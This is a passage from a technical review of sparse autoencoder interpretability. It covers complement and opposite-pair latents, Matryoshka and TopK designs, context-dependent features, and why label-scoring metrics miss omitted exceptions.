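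Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents that were active on more than 0.5 percent of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated it on the kind of web text used in training. This fits the theory, but the test is easy to pass, because a single token on which the Labrador latent fires without the dog latent can be enough. The result rules out strict hierarchies between these latents, but some pairs could still nearly always fire together.

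The same SAE produced violations on other kinds of text. On French Wikipedia, a latent that normally responds to foreign words in English text fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was active. In code, a latent for stray spaces fired throughout the indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text fired only inside nested indentation. So whether two latents are mutually exclusive depends on the text, and a label whose exception is correct for web text could be wrong for code.

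The theory describes an ideal dictionary with the best activations for each input. A real SAE computes its activations with a single layer, which may not find the best ones. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be the best one.

### Can a latent fire on everything but one concept?

A latent with a ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) proves when such a boundary can separate a concept from everything else. Roughly, no weighted average of activations with the concept can equal a weighted average of activations without it. This condition is almost the same for both sides. If a latent can fire only on B, reversing its encoder direction and adjusting its bias gives a latent that fires on everything except B. Geometry doesn't rule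 out complement features, so any obstacle has to come from training.

The cost of a complement is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that B is either present or absent, and that its presence adds a direction $v$ of length 1 to the model's activations:

$$x = c + Bv, \qquad B = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } B = 0.$$

Suppose also that the SAE reconstructs $x$ perfectly, that it is trained with an L1 penalty, and that its decoder constant $b^{dec}$ can take any value. Two simple solutions are then possible.

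| Decoder constant | Latent's direction | Latent fires when | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | $v$ | B is present | $p$ |
| $c + v$ | $-v$ | B is absent | $1 - p$ |

In the second option, the constant assumes that B is present, and the latent subtracts it when it isn't. The SAE could also put the constant partway between, at $c + tv$, and use two latents, one to add the rest of $v$ and the other to subtract the excess. The cost is then

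$$p(1 - t) + (1 - p)t,$$

which is a straight line in $t$, so its lowest point is at one end unless $p$ is exactly one half. The cheapest solution is to treat the more common state as the default and use a latent for the rarer one.

For example, suppose that 90 percent of tokens are outside quotation marks. A latent for "outside quotation marks" would add 0.9 to the sparsity penalty on average, while a latent for "inside quotation marks" would add only 0.1 and carry the same information. Training should therefore replace the "outside" latent with an "inside" latent that points in the opposite direction. This is an ordinary presence feature, which an explainer could label from its top examples.

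By this argument, an SAE favors whichever latent fires less often, whether or not its rule contains a "not". If 90 percent of the training text is in English, the favored latent is the one that fires on everything *except* English. Its label would need an exclusion, or a positive phrase that means the same thing, such as "foreign languages". If the corpus is mostly Chinese, the favored latent might be the one for English. The same variable in the same language model could therefore get a positive label in one SAE and a negative label in another.

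Exception features don't have this problem. U.S. cities other than New York and Los Angeles make up far less than half of all tokens, so a latent for them adds little to the sparsity penalty. Default features can also persist if they are on only in a setting that is rare in the SAE's training data. The "can't answer" features, for example, are on by default only when someone asks the assistant a question, which is rare in ordinary web text.

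Ordinary language model training has no sparsity penalty, so a neuron can be active on nearly every token without adding to the loss. Complement features may therefore be more common among neurons than among SAE latents, though this is inferred from how the two are trained, not from a survey of either. If a network contains a neuron that fires everywhere except inside quotations, an SAE trained on that layer would probably represent it as a latent for quotations. Someone who read only the SAE's labels would not learn that the neuron fires outside quotations.

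### Latents that come in opposite pairs

Dorrell finds the same threshold for variables with many possible values. With a very small penalty, the best constant for a single variable is its median. If the variable is at its lowest value more than half the time, the median is that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values fall on both sides of the constant, so the optimal dictionary needs two latents with opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below it. Neither is on more than half the time. When Dorrell optimized ten latents to encode a single number that was rarely at its minimum, only two ended up active, as the theory predicted.

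Real SAEs contain many such pairs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. To find opposite pairs, they gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left[\cos(w_i^{enc}, w_j^{enc}) \cdot \cos(w_i^{dec}, w_j^{dec})\right].$$

If another latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but the researchers found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in SAEs with different activation functions.

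The frequently firing latents could have been a side effect of training. To find out, Sun and colleagues removed their directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no frequently firing latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser latents didn't have this effect. The network therefore seems to have some variables that are nearly always relevant, and the SAE splits each into two halves. Several of these variables track the token's position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, while some pairs of latents in the middle layers seem to change their meaning with the topic.

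Dorrell points out that the dense latents in this study never fire on more than half of the tokens, as the theory predicts. The test on GPT-2 gives more direct evidence. Every pair of latents tested was off together on some tokens. A latent for B and a latent for everything but B would never both be off, so none of the latents tested was an exact complement of another.

The L1 argument may not be the whole explanation, because opposite pairs also occur in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. For a variable that is only present or absent, the argument still works, since a latent for the rarer state uses one of the $k$ places less often. For a variable with many values, a pair helps because both latents can stay off when the value is close to the middle, with only a small error, whereas a single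 latent that measures from the lowest value would have to be on almost all the time.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. As *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes, its latents have a fixed order, and training requires a good reconstruction of the input from the first few, from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Because the early latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones, they tend to represent broad features, while later latents add detail.

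In the parent and child example, suppose the parent's latent is in the smallest group and the child's latent is only in a larger one. If the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs with the child, the smallest group would lose the parent direction on those inputs and its reconstruction error would rise, so the parent's latent has to keep firing. This protection depends on the parent's latent being in a smaller group than the child's. If both were in the smallest group, the child's latent could still absorb the parent.

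Karvonen and colleagues compared seven kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in the usual range of about 40 to 200 active latents per token, and their absorption got only slightly worse with a larger dictionary. Above 200 active latents, they often did no better than other designs on the benchmark.

The main drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is that, at the same sparsity, they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs did. Some loss of accuracy is expected, since avoiding absorption means using two latents where one would be enough. In the toy example, this raises the average number of active latents from 0.25 back to 0.30. Training also takes more computation because the SAE reconstructs each input several times.

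Matryoshka SAEs still have redundant latents, and separate training runs can produce different ones. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make them more consistent by repeatedly training an SAE, keeping the latents that mattered most for predicting the next token, and retraining with their encoder directions fixed. Seven rounds produced a core of 197 latents, and new SAEs built around this core improved on several SAEBench metrics. With a stable core, a carefully checked label, including its exceptions, could carry over to the next SAE, provided that the other latents don't change when the labeled latent fires.

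Chanin and colleagues suggest leaving the absorption in place and undoing it afterwards, and are hopeful about meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The same analysis of latent 1085 might reveal the "starts with S" component that a label based on examples leaves out. This would show which latent had absorbed the first-letter information, but latent 6510 would still not activate on "short".

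### Latents with a sign

Another change lets latents take negative values. An AbsoluteTopK SAE keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both halves of a variable. Dorrell, citing results from Sun and colleagues, reports that the opposite pairs disappear in such SAEs.

Signed latents make the dictionary more compact but complicate labeling. Each one needs one label for its positive activations and another for its negative ones, and a pipeline that looks only at the highest activations would miss the negative ones. But both sets of activations would appear in a single record, so an explainer could compare them directly instead of searching thousands of latents for the matching one.

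Signed latents wouldn't by themselves prevent absorption, because one active latent still incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two, whatever their signs. They also wouldn't change the argument about complements, because a penalty on absolute values is still lower when the more common state is the default.

### Silence caused by competition

In a TopK SAE, a latent can be inactive even though nothing inhibits it. Its pre-activation may be positive, but the SAE sets its activation to zero if at least $k$ other latents have higher pre-activations. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. For example, the city latent could be inactive on a sentence about Chicago because the sentence strongly activates many other latents. An explainer that treated this sentence as a counterexample might invent an exception to account for it.

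In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. The table gives averages for rare latents, those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs.

| $k$ | Rare latents still active after paraphrasing |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
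| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Dictionary size made little difference, but allowing more active latents made each one less reliable. A larger $k$ lets in latents with scores very close to the cutoff, where a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, the last place available, fell to 155th after a paraphrase. Of the active latents nearest the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest from it.

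Some of these losses may be legitimate, since a latent that tracks a particular word should stop activating when the paraphrase removes that word. The researchers also averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAE, so the figures don't directly show how latents behave on individual tokens.

One of several attempted repairs, forcing a wider gap at the cutoff, lowered the share of rare latents that stayed active from 58 to 43 percent and roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error. A more targeted method takes the latents that are active on a text and trains the SAE to keep them ranked above their closest competitors on the text's paraphrase. On texts not used to choose the method, this raised the share from 46.7 to 55.5 percent, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The share rose by only 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B.

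The choice of $k$ therefore trades one kind of missed activation for another. Allowing more active latents reduces absorption, according to Chanin and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues, and it improves reconstruction. But in the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, it also made rare latents more likely to stop activating when the wording changed. A label could in principle mention the gaps left by absorption, because they are consistent, like the one at "short". The gaps left by competition depend on whatever else is in the text, so a short label can't describe them well.

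## What happens when a feature depends on its context?

The latent that fires on "rihgt" in Python code does not fire on the same kind of typo in an English essay. This is because the latent also requires code, not because the essay contains an excepted item like "New York". Anyone relying on the label "typos" would expect the latent to fire on the essay.

As an invented example, suppose a latent's pre-activation gets +3 from a typo, +3 from surrounding code and a constant −4. On a typo in code the total is 2, so the latent fires. The total is −1 on a typo in an essay or on correct code, and −4 on a recipe, so it doesn't fire. It stays off in the essay because the typo alone doesn't excite it enough to overcome the constant, not because anything in the essay inhibits it.

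A different latent could get +3 from a typo, −4 from ordinary prose and a constant −1. Its activations on the same four texts would also be 2, 0, 0 and 0. A search for inhibitors could find the cause in this latent, because the essay's prose cancels the typo's excitation, but a latent that merely requires code has no inhibitor to find.

Missing excitation may be the more common cause when a small change in wording silences a latent. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel" in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the latents that were active on "shovel", even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

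In Gemma 3 270M, one of the smaller models, many of the lost latents had already been active at an earlier layer. At the layer where they disappeared, about 80 percent of these latents had a pre-activation close to zero on the noun, and few had a clearly negative one. This suggests that they lost excitation, although inhibition that only just cancelled the excitation would give the same result. Absorption is probably not the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way.

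Some of the losses may be reasonable. A latent that tracks the word directly after "a" should switch off on a noun when "yellow" comes between the two. Its label would have to mention position, but an explainer that receives a list of nouns might leave that out. Bolik and colleagues found that the lost latents had slightly lower label scores than those that stayed active, which they treat as weak evidence that current labels describe such latents less well.

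### What a short snippet leaves out

Context conditions are in one way easier to label than exceptions, because every text that activates the latent meets the condition. An exception such as "New York" never activates the city latent, so it is missing from the explainer's activating examples. An explainer that looks for what its examples have in common could well answer "typos in code".

This works only if the snippets include the condition. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, the language model processes 256 tokens at a time, but the explainer receives 32-token snippets. Code is usually recognizable in 32 tokens. Other conditions appear only once, far from the token on which the latent fires. For example, a latent might fire on medical advice only if the text has introduced the speaker as a fictional doctor.

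Suppose this latent fires at token 200, the introduction is equally likely to be at any earlier token, and the snippet begins 16 tokens before the firing. The snippet then has a 16/200, or 8 percent, chance of including the introduction. Of 40 snippets, about three would mention a fictional doctor. The explainer's instructions allow it to ignore uninformative examples, so it might well discard those three and write "medical advice". With 128-token snippets that begin 64 tokens before the firing, the chance rises to 32 percent, and about 13 of the 40 would include the introduction.

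The scorer receives the same cut snippets, most of which wouldn't show whether the speaker was fictional, so even the correct label might score little better than "medical advice". The figures here come from an invented layout, not a measurement.

Longer snippets also give the explainer more text to search. Lengthening forty snippets from 32 to 256 tokens each increases the prompt from 1,280 tokens to 10,240, and nearly all of that text is irrelevant to why the latent fired.

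### When the corpus hides the condition

Even a complete document may not reveal a condition if the corpus always pairs it with the concept. Let $C$ be the labeled concept and $K$ the condition, and suppose the latent fires on $C$ exactly when $K$ holds. The sensitivity of the label "$C$" is then

$$P(\text{fires} \mid C) = P(K \mid C),$$

which depends on the corpus as well as on the latent. If 99 percent of the typos in a corpus are in code, the label "typos" has a sensitivity of 99 percent there. On a corpus of student essays, the same label for the same latent would have a sensitivity near zero.

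An explainer can also make the opposite mistake and add a condition that doesn't exist. If a latent fires on all typos but the corpus contains only code, the explainer may write "typos in code". The activating examples would be the same if the latent fired only on typos in code.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a label can depend on the corpus. They studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, using sentences from four datasets. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia passages that most activated it described historical events and often began with a date. In the sentences from novels that most activated it, characters pulled a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

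To see how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top examples and in 14 percent of the random sets. Across the four datasets, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns just as often, in 82 percent of sets, for random directions in the activation space. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a particular meaning. They attribute the patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbors and resemble one another. The four datasets also occupy separate regions of the space, so each supplies a different group of neighbors.

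Some directions seemed to have a consistent meaning within one dataset. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset, but for only 7.4 percent in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering passages. They call a direction that is meaningful only within one dataset a "dataset-level" concept. It is in effect a context-dependent feature, where the context is the kind of text.

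An SAE should separate at least some of the meanings that a BERT neuron mixes. But Dorrell's SAE latents for GPT-2 fired on unexpected things in French and in code, which suggests that latents can also mix meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

### Tests with known answers

For a real latent, nobody knows the correct label in advance. Two older benchmarks avoid this problem by building artificial units with known rules, some of which include conditions or exceptions.

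For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions and had language models describe them from inputs and outputs, without seeing the code. Some functions had an altered part, such as one that maps each country to its capital except for countries in Asia. Others make an exception for South America, where they return "undefined".

An interpreter is more likely to miss the altered part when it is small, just as it is more likely to miss a small exception. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an interpreter that tried ten countries at random would miss all of them about half the time. It would miss Asia only about one time in twenty.

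Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways of interpreting a function. In the first row of the table, GPT-4 received fixed examples, as in most labeling pipelines. In the other rows, it chose its own inputs, with or without the examples as a starting point. Random guessing would score 0.33.

| GPT-4's evidence | Functions that detect a concept | Factual relations, such as countries and capitals |
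|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Its own inputs | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fixed examples, then its own inputs | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Without examples, the models tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that detects, say, arachnids. Giving them examples solved that problem, and letting GPT-4 experiment afterwards helped on factual relations.

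But the relation scores don't show how often GPT-4 found the exceptions. To score a description, another model used it in ten tests to pick the correct input-output pair from three options. For a function with an altered part, only two of the ten tests came from that part, so a description that omitted the exception could still score 0.8. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the models generally described a function's overall behavior but could miss small alterations, even though the prompt for numerical functions included a warning that there might be one.

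The same group then built MAIA, an agent that experiments on neurons in image models (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). It runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. MAIA often begins by requesting the 15 images that activate a neuron most. It forms a hypothesis, writes a short program to test it, and receives the neuron's activations along with copies of the images with the most active regions highlighted. The program can generate new images or edit existing ones, for example to compare a bowtie on a pet with a bowtie on a child. MAIA then revises its hypothesis and repeats the process until it writes a label.

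Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons made from an object detector. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others responded to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges compared pairs of labels with the true rule. They preferred MAIA's label to that of MILAN, an earlier system that works only from top examples, in 73 percent of trials. They preferred MAIA's label to one by human experts who used the same tools in 53 percent.

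These figures pool all three types of neuron, so they don't show whether MAIA did worse on the conditional ones. Another test compared how strongly neurons responded to new images generated from each label and to unrelated images, such as a red bus. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs only when there is a leash, but its label is just "dogs". The bus image can't expose the omission, so the label's score would drop only if some of the generated dog images had no leash.

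To discover the condition, MAIA would need a picture of a dog without a leash, and its tools were bad at leaving things out. The conference version of *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* gives "a flagpole without a flag" as a prompt that the image generator sometimes got wrong. The editing tool sometimes failed to remove objects or removed the wrong one. If the leash was still there after the edit, the neuron would still fire, and MAIA could wrongly conclude that the leash didn't matter. The researchers told MAIA to phrase edits positively, such as replacing a bowtie with a plain shirt, but some edits still failed. Removing an object with these tools was much less reliable than deleting a word from a text.

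GPT-4 and GPT-4V are several generations old, and current models would presumably do better on both benchmarks. Cost is a separate obstacle. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for an SAE dictionary with thousands of latents, though affordable for a few preselected ones.

### Latents whose subject changes from text to text

In all these examples, the condition is the same in every text. But Sun and colleagues found latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, which they call *context-binding latents*, for which even the concept seems to change from text to text. These latents come in opposite pairs, fire on long runs of consecutive tokens, and appear to track the main ideas of the text. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino while its partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference.

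They tested the idea by steering, which means changing the model's activations along a latent's direction as it generates text:

1. They gave the model a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair fired.
2. The model wrote a continuation without any intervention. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether it was closer to the phrases of one latent or the other, or whether this was unclear.
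3. They removed both latents' directions from the activations, added one of them back at twice its earlier strength in that text, and had the model write a new continuation for Gemini to judge.

The researchers then measured how often steering, when it changed the judgment, changed it in the intended direction. For one pair, it did so in 81.5 percent of those cases. Adding a latent's direction therefore tended to bring up the idea that the latent had tracked earlier in the same text.

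Next, they had the continuations judged against phrases that had activated the latents in *other* texts. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the share of "unclear" judgments rose from 2–5 percent to 53–80 percent. If a latent had always stood for casinos, its phrases from other texts would also have been about casinos, and the comparison should have stayed fairly easy.

The label "casino facts" would be accurate for one text and wrong for nearly all others, including other texts about casinos, where the latent might track something else or not activate. The latent resembles the phrase "the defendant", which refers to a different person in each trial and has to be defined by describing the role rather than listing people.

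Sun and colleagues also had a language model label the latent from the casino example. It wrote specific labels, such as one about the band Greta Van Fleet, when its five examples all came from one text. Its labels were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when the five examples came from different texts.

Sun and colleagues think the specific ideas that steering brings up favor the binding explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it. Labels for any latent can become too specific when all the examples come from one text, so some loss of detail is unsurprising. The latents might also represent a single abstract property that is hard to put into words. Running the same test on ordinary latents would show how much "unclear" judgments rise when a latent's meaning is stable. The 11 pairs are the ones that steered best, so the results may not apply to other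 frequently firing latents.

### Which conditions can a labeler recover?

More text helps with some conditions and not with others.

| Condition | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible near the concept | A typo must be in code | Typos outside code on which the latent is silent |
| Stated once, far from the concept | Medical advice must come from a fictional doctor | Longer snippets, with and without the introduction |
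| Met by almost every case in the corpus | A typo must be in code, but the corpus is nearly all code | Texts from another corpus |
| Set by neighboring words | "Shovel" must come directly after "a" | Pairs of texts that differ by one word |
| Different in each text | One of the text's main ideas | Many firings from each of several texts |

A more varied corpus helps only if the pipeline keeps the relevant examples. Suppose someone adds a million student essays to a corpus of code. If the latent fires on typos in the essays, some of those typos can appear among the examples, and the explainer can drop the false condition "in code". If the latent doesn't fire on the essays, a pipeline that collects only activating snippets will leave the explainer's prompt unchanged, even though the essays contain the evidence that the latent requires code.

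The usual mixture of snippets from many texts is a poor choice for context-binding latents, because each text contributes a fragment of a different idea. Grouping the snippets by text would let the explainer detect that the latent is consistent within each text but changes between them. The explainer might then produce a label such as "one of the main ideas of the current text". A scorer couldn't predict activations from that label alone, because the label doesn't specify which idea the latent tracks in a new text. But the scorer could make reasonable predictions for the second half of a text if it were given the activations for the first half.

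## Do label scores catch a missing exception?

Suppose a pipeline labels the invented city latent "U.S. cities" and leaves out the exception for New York and Los Angeles. Most people who use the label won't check it against texts themselves, so they rely on its score. The score can reveal the missing exception only if the test includes texts about New York or Los Angeles and those texts lower the score enough to notice. Many scoring methods don't meet both conditions.

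### Two tests for a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues put the scoring methods of 19 studies into one framework. In this framework, a metric computes a label's score from two lists, one of how strongly a unit responds to each input and one of whether each input fits the label. The researchers then damaged correct labels in two ways and checked whether 18 metrics gave the damaged labels lower scores.

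The *missing-labels test* marked a random half of the inputs that fit the label as not fitting, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* marked random other inputs as fitting until the number that fit had doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad, like "U.S. cities". A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units in every version of the tests.

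One version used real neurons and probes from image and language models. Another simulated ideal units whose activations match a concept exactly. The table gives the share of units whose score fell.

| Metric | Label too narrow, real units | Label too broad, real units | Label too broad, ideal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (strongest inputs only) | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% | 100% |
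| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 70% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 60% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 88% | 60% | 44% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% |

AUC is the chance that a random input on which the unit fires gets a higher prediction than a random input on which it doesn't. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Only the last five metrics in the table passed.

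A score based only on activating inputs, like Anthropic's ratings for Claude 3 Sonnet, cannot show that a label is too broad. Adding random inputs, as OpenAI did, helps less than one might expect.

Real exceptions aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random extra inputs with the next larger category in a dictionary of concepts. For neurons in an image classifier, F1 then fell in nearly all cases. The correlation computed on top-activating and random inputs fell in 70 percent, still far too few to pass the test.

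They also tested whether each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for units with a known function. Correlation on a uniform sample did best, scoring 0.88, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Its score fell to 0.66 on a sample of half top and half random inputs.

### Why rarity hides the error

Most of the failures happen because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, and its label fits those inputs plus an equal number on which the unit does not fire. The label is wrong on a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, so its accuracy is $1 - \gamma$. If the unit fires on one input in 10,000, accuracy is still 99.99 percent, because almost all inputs neither fit the label nor activate the unit. F1 ignores those inputs, so it falls from 1 to 2/3 however rarely the unit fires.

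A score computed on top and random inputs can miss an exception because the sample may not include one. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs of each kind. The top inputs all activate the unit, so only the random ones can include an input that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit. If each random input has probability $\gamma$ of being such an exception, the chance of sampling at least one is $1-(1-\gamma)^{25}$, which almost exactly predicts how often the score fell in their simulation.

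| Share of inputs on which the unit fires | Chance that the sample includes an error | How often the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

SAE latents usually fire on few tokens. In the SAE that contains the latent for words starting with S, the average latent fires on about 0.4 percent of tokens.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five top texts and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the five random texts will include one only 0.5 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

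A better metric doesn't help if the sample lacks the exception. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1, which passed both tests, but computes it on 50 activating sequences and 50 random silent ones. If one silent sequence in 1,000 mentions New York or Los Angeles, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the 50 does. A scorer that makes no mistakes would then give "U.S. cities" an F1 of 1. If one of the 50 does mention either city, the F1 is still 0.99. On the earlier sample of 100 city mentions, where the latent is silent on 30, the same label has an F1 of 0.82.

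Smaller samples make this worse. The score in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive texts per latent. If the inactive texts are random, the chance that at least one mentions New York or Los Angeles is 0.4 percent. With the 100 inactive snippets that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used for each label, the chance is still only about 10 percent.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 texts on which the latent is silent but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. These are more likely than other silent texts to expose an error. If a New York latent has absorbed the general city direction, its decoder direction partly matches the city latent's, so the city latent's texts could be among the 50. But the similarity may be slight, as it was for the "short" latent, so other latents could easily rank as more similar.

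*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) instead proposes comparing a latent with others that tend to fire on the same inputs, and testing whether its label distinguishes it from them. This test addresses another problem with broad labels: many latents can share one. In one set of annotations, 101 latents had the label "plural nouns". The test may miss an absorbing latent, though, because such a latent fires where the general one doesn't.

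Another option is to keep oversampling the top inputs but correct for it in the calculation, as Oikarinen and colleagues suggest. This removes the bias, but the sample still has to include the exception. If one text in 1,000 mentions a member of the category and 5 percent of those are exceptions, it takes 20,000 random texts on average to find an exception.

### Small exceptions and nearly constant latents

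Even on a complete sample, a metric that passes both tests can give a wrong label an excellent score. Suppose a latent fires on all of category A except for a share $q$, which is B, and its label is "A". Every firing fits the label, so the specificity is 1, and the sensitivity is $1-q$. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-q)}{2-q}.$$

The table shows this for exceptions of different sizes. The correlation is about $\sqrt{1-q}$, assuming that A is rare and that activations are either on or off.

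| Share of A that is B | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.824 | 0.700 | 0.837 |
| 5% | 0.974 | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

Leaving out an exception that makes up 5 percent of the category lowers F1 by 0.026, far more than the 0.001 drop that the extra-labels test requires. But someone checking a label sees only its score of 0.974, which looks like a success without the correct label's score for comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. The mildest version of the extra-labels test that they tried made labels a third broader, which corresponds to leaving out an exception that makes up a quarter of the category.

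A difference of 0.026 is also small compared with the noise in real scores. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents on several random draws of examples from one corpus. Differences between latents that persisted across draws explained only 18 percent of the variation in detection scores for Pythia-160M and 7 percent for Apertus-8B. The ten latents that scored best on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict.

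Complement features are a more extreme case. Suppose a latent fires on 99 percent of inputs and its label is "any text". All the firings fit the label, and 99 percent of the inputs that fit make the latent fire, so F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.99}{1.99} \approx 0.995.$$

For the label "any text", IoU and AUPRC are 0.99, and the cosine similarity is 0.995 if the latent is either on or off. These scores suggest an excellent label, although it omits the exception, which is all that distinguishes this latent from a constant. The correlation is undefined because the label fits every input, so the list of fits doesn't vary and the formula divides zero by zero.

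The tests couldn't have revealed this problem, because the ideal units fired on at most 49.9 percent of inputs. If a unit fires on more than half of the inputs, no label can fit twice as many inputs as the unit fires on.

One remedy is to score how well a label predicts silence. The label "any text" predicts no silences, so its F1 for silence is 0, while "any text outside quotation marks" could get 1. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on firings and on silences, would give "any text" 0.5, no better than chance. Balanced accuracy failed the extra-labels test because it does badly with units that fire rarely. The right metric therefore depends on whether the unit's firings or its silences are rare.

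Cosine similarity is also unreliable for units that are nearly always on, because it tends to match units with a high average activation to very general concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in an image classifier's concept neurons, cosine similarity became nearly useless for identifying the correct labels, although the neurons distinguished between inputs exactly as before. The other metrics, including correlation, which subtracts the average, gave unchanged results.

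### How much of a score depends on the label?

A scorer might do well without using the label much. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2. The silent snippets had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and the activating ones had 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the silent snippets have, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

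Without that extra knowledge, a similar rule still reached 0.902 on another 500 latents, against 0.844 for the models. When Chen removed these cues, the scores from Llama, one of the scorers, stayed about the same, so the result doesn't show that the scorers were counting marks. A score of 0.84 is weak evidence that a label is accurate if a rule that ignores the label can beat it, but the analysis didn't show that published rankings of latents are wrong.

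Chen recommends scoring each latent with another latent's label as well as its own. On texts cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it used the right labels and at 0.013 when it used shuffled ones, so it must have used the labels. But this comparison is too easy a test for a missing exception, because "U.S. cities" would beat a random label whether or not the latent fires on New York. A harder test would score "U.S. cities" and "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles" on the same texts. If both labels get the same score, those texts can't be used to tell which one is right.

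### Errors in real labels

Huang and colleagues made broad labels easier to detect by starting from the label instead of a random sample of text. For each of the 300 GPT-2 XL neurons in their audit, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. They took a second set of sentences from texts on which the neuron fired. GPT-3.5's list for "U.S. cities" would almost certainly include New York and Los Angeles, however rare they are in a random sample, but its list for "words that start with S" could easily leave out "short".

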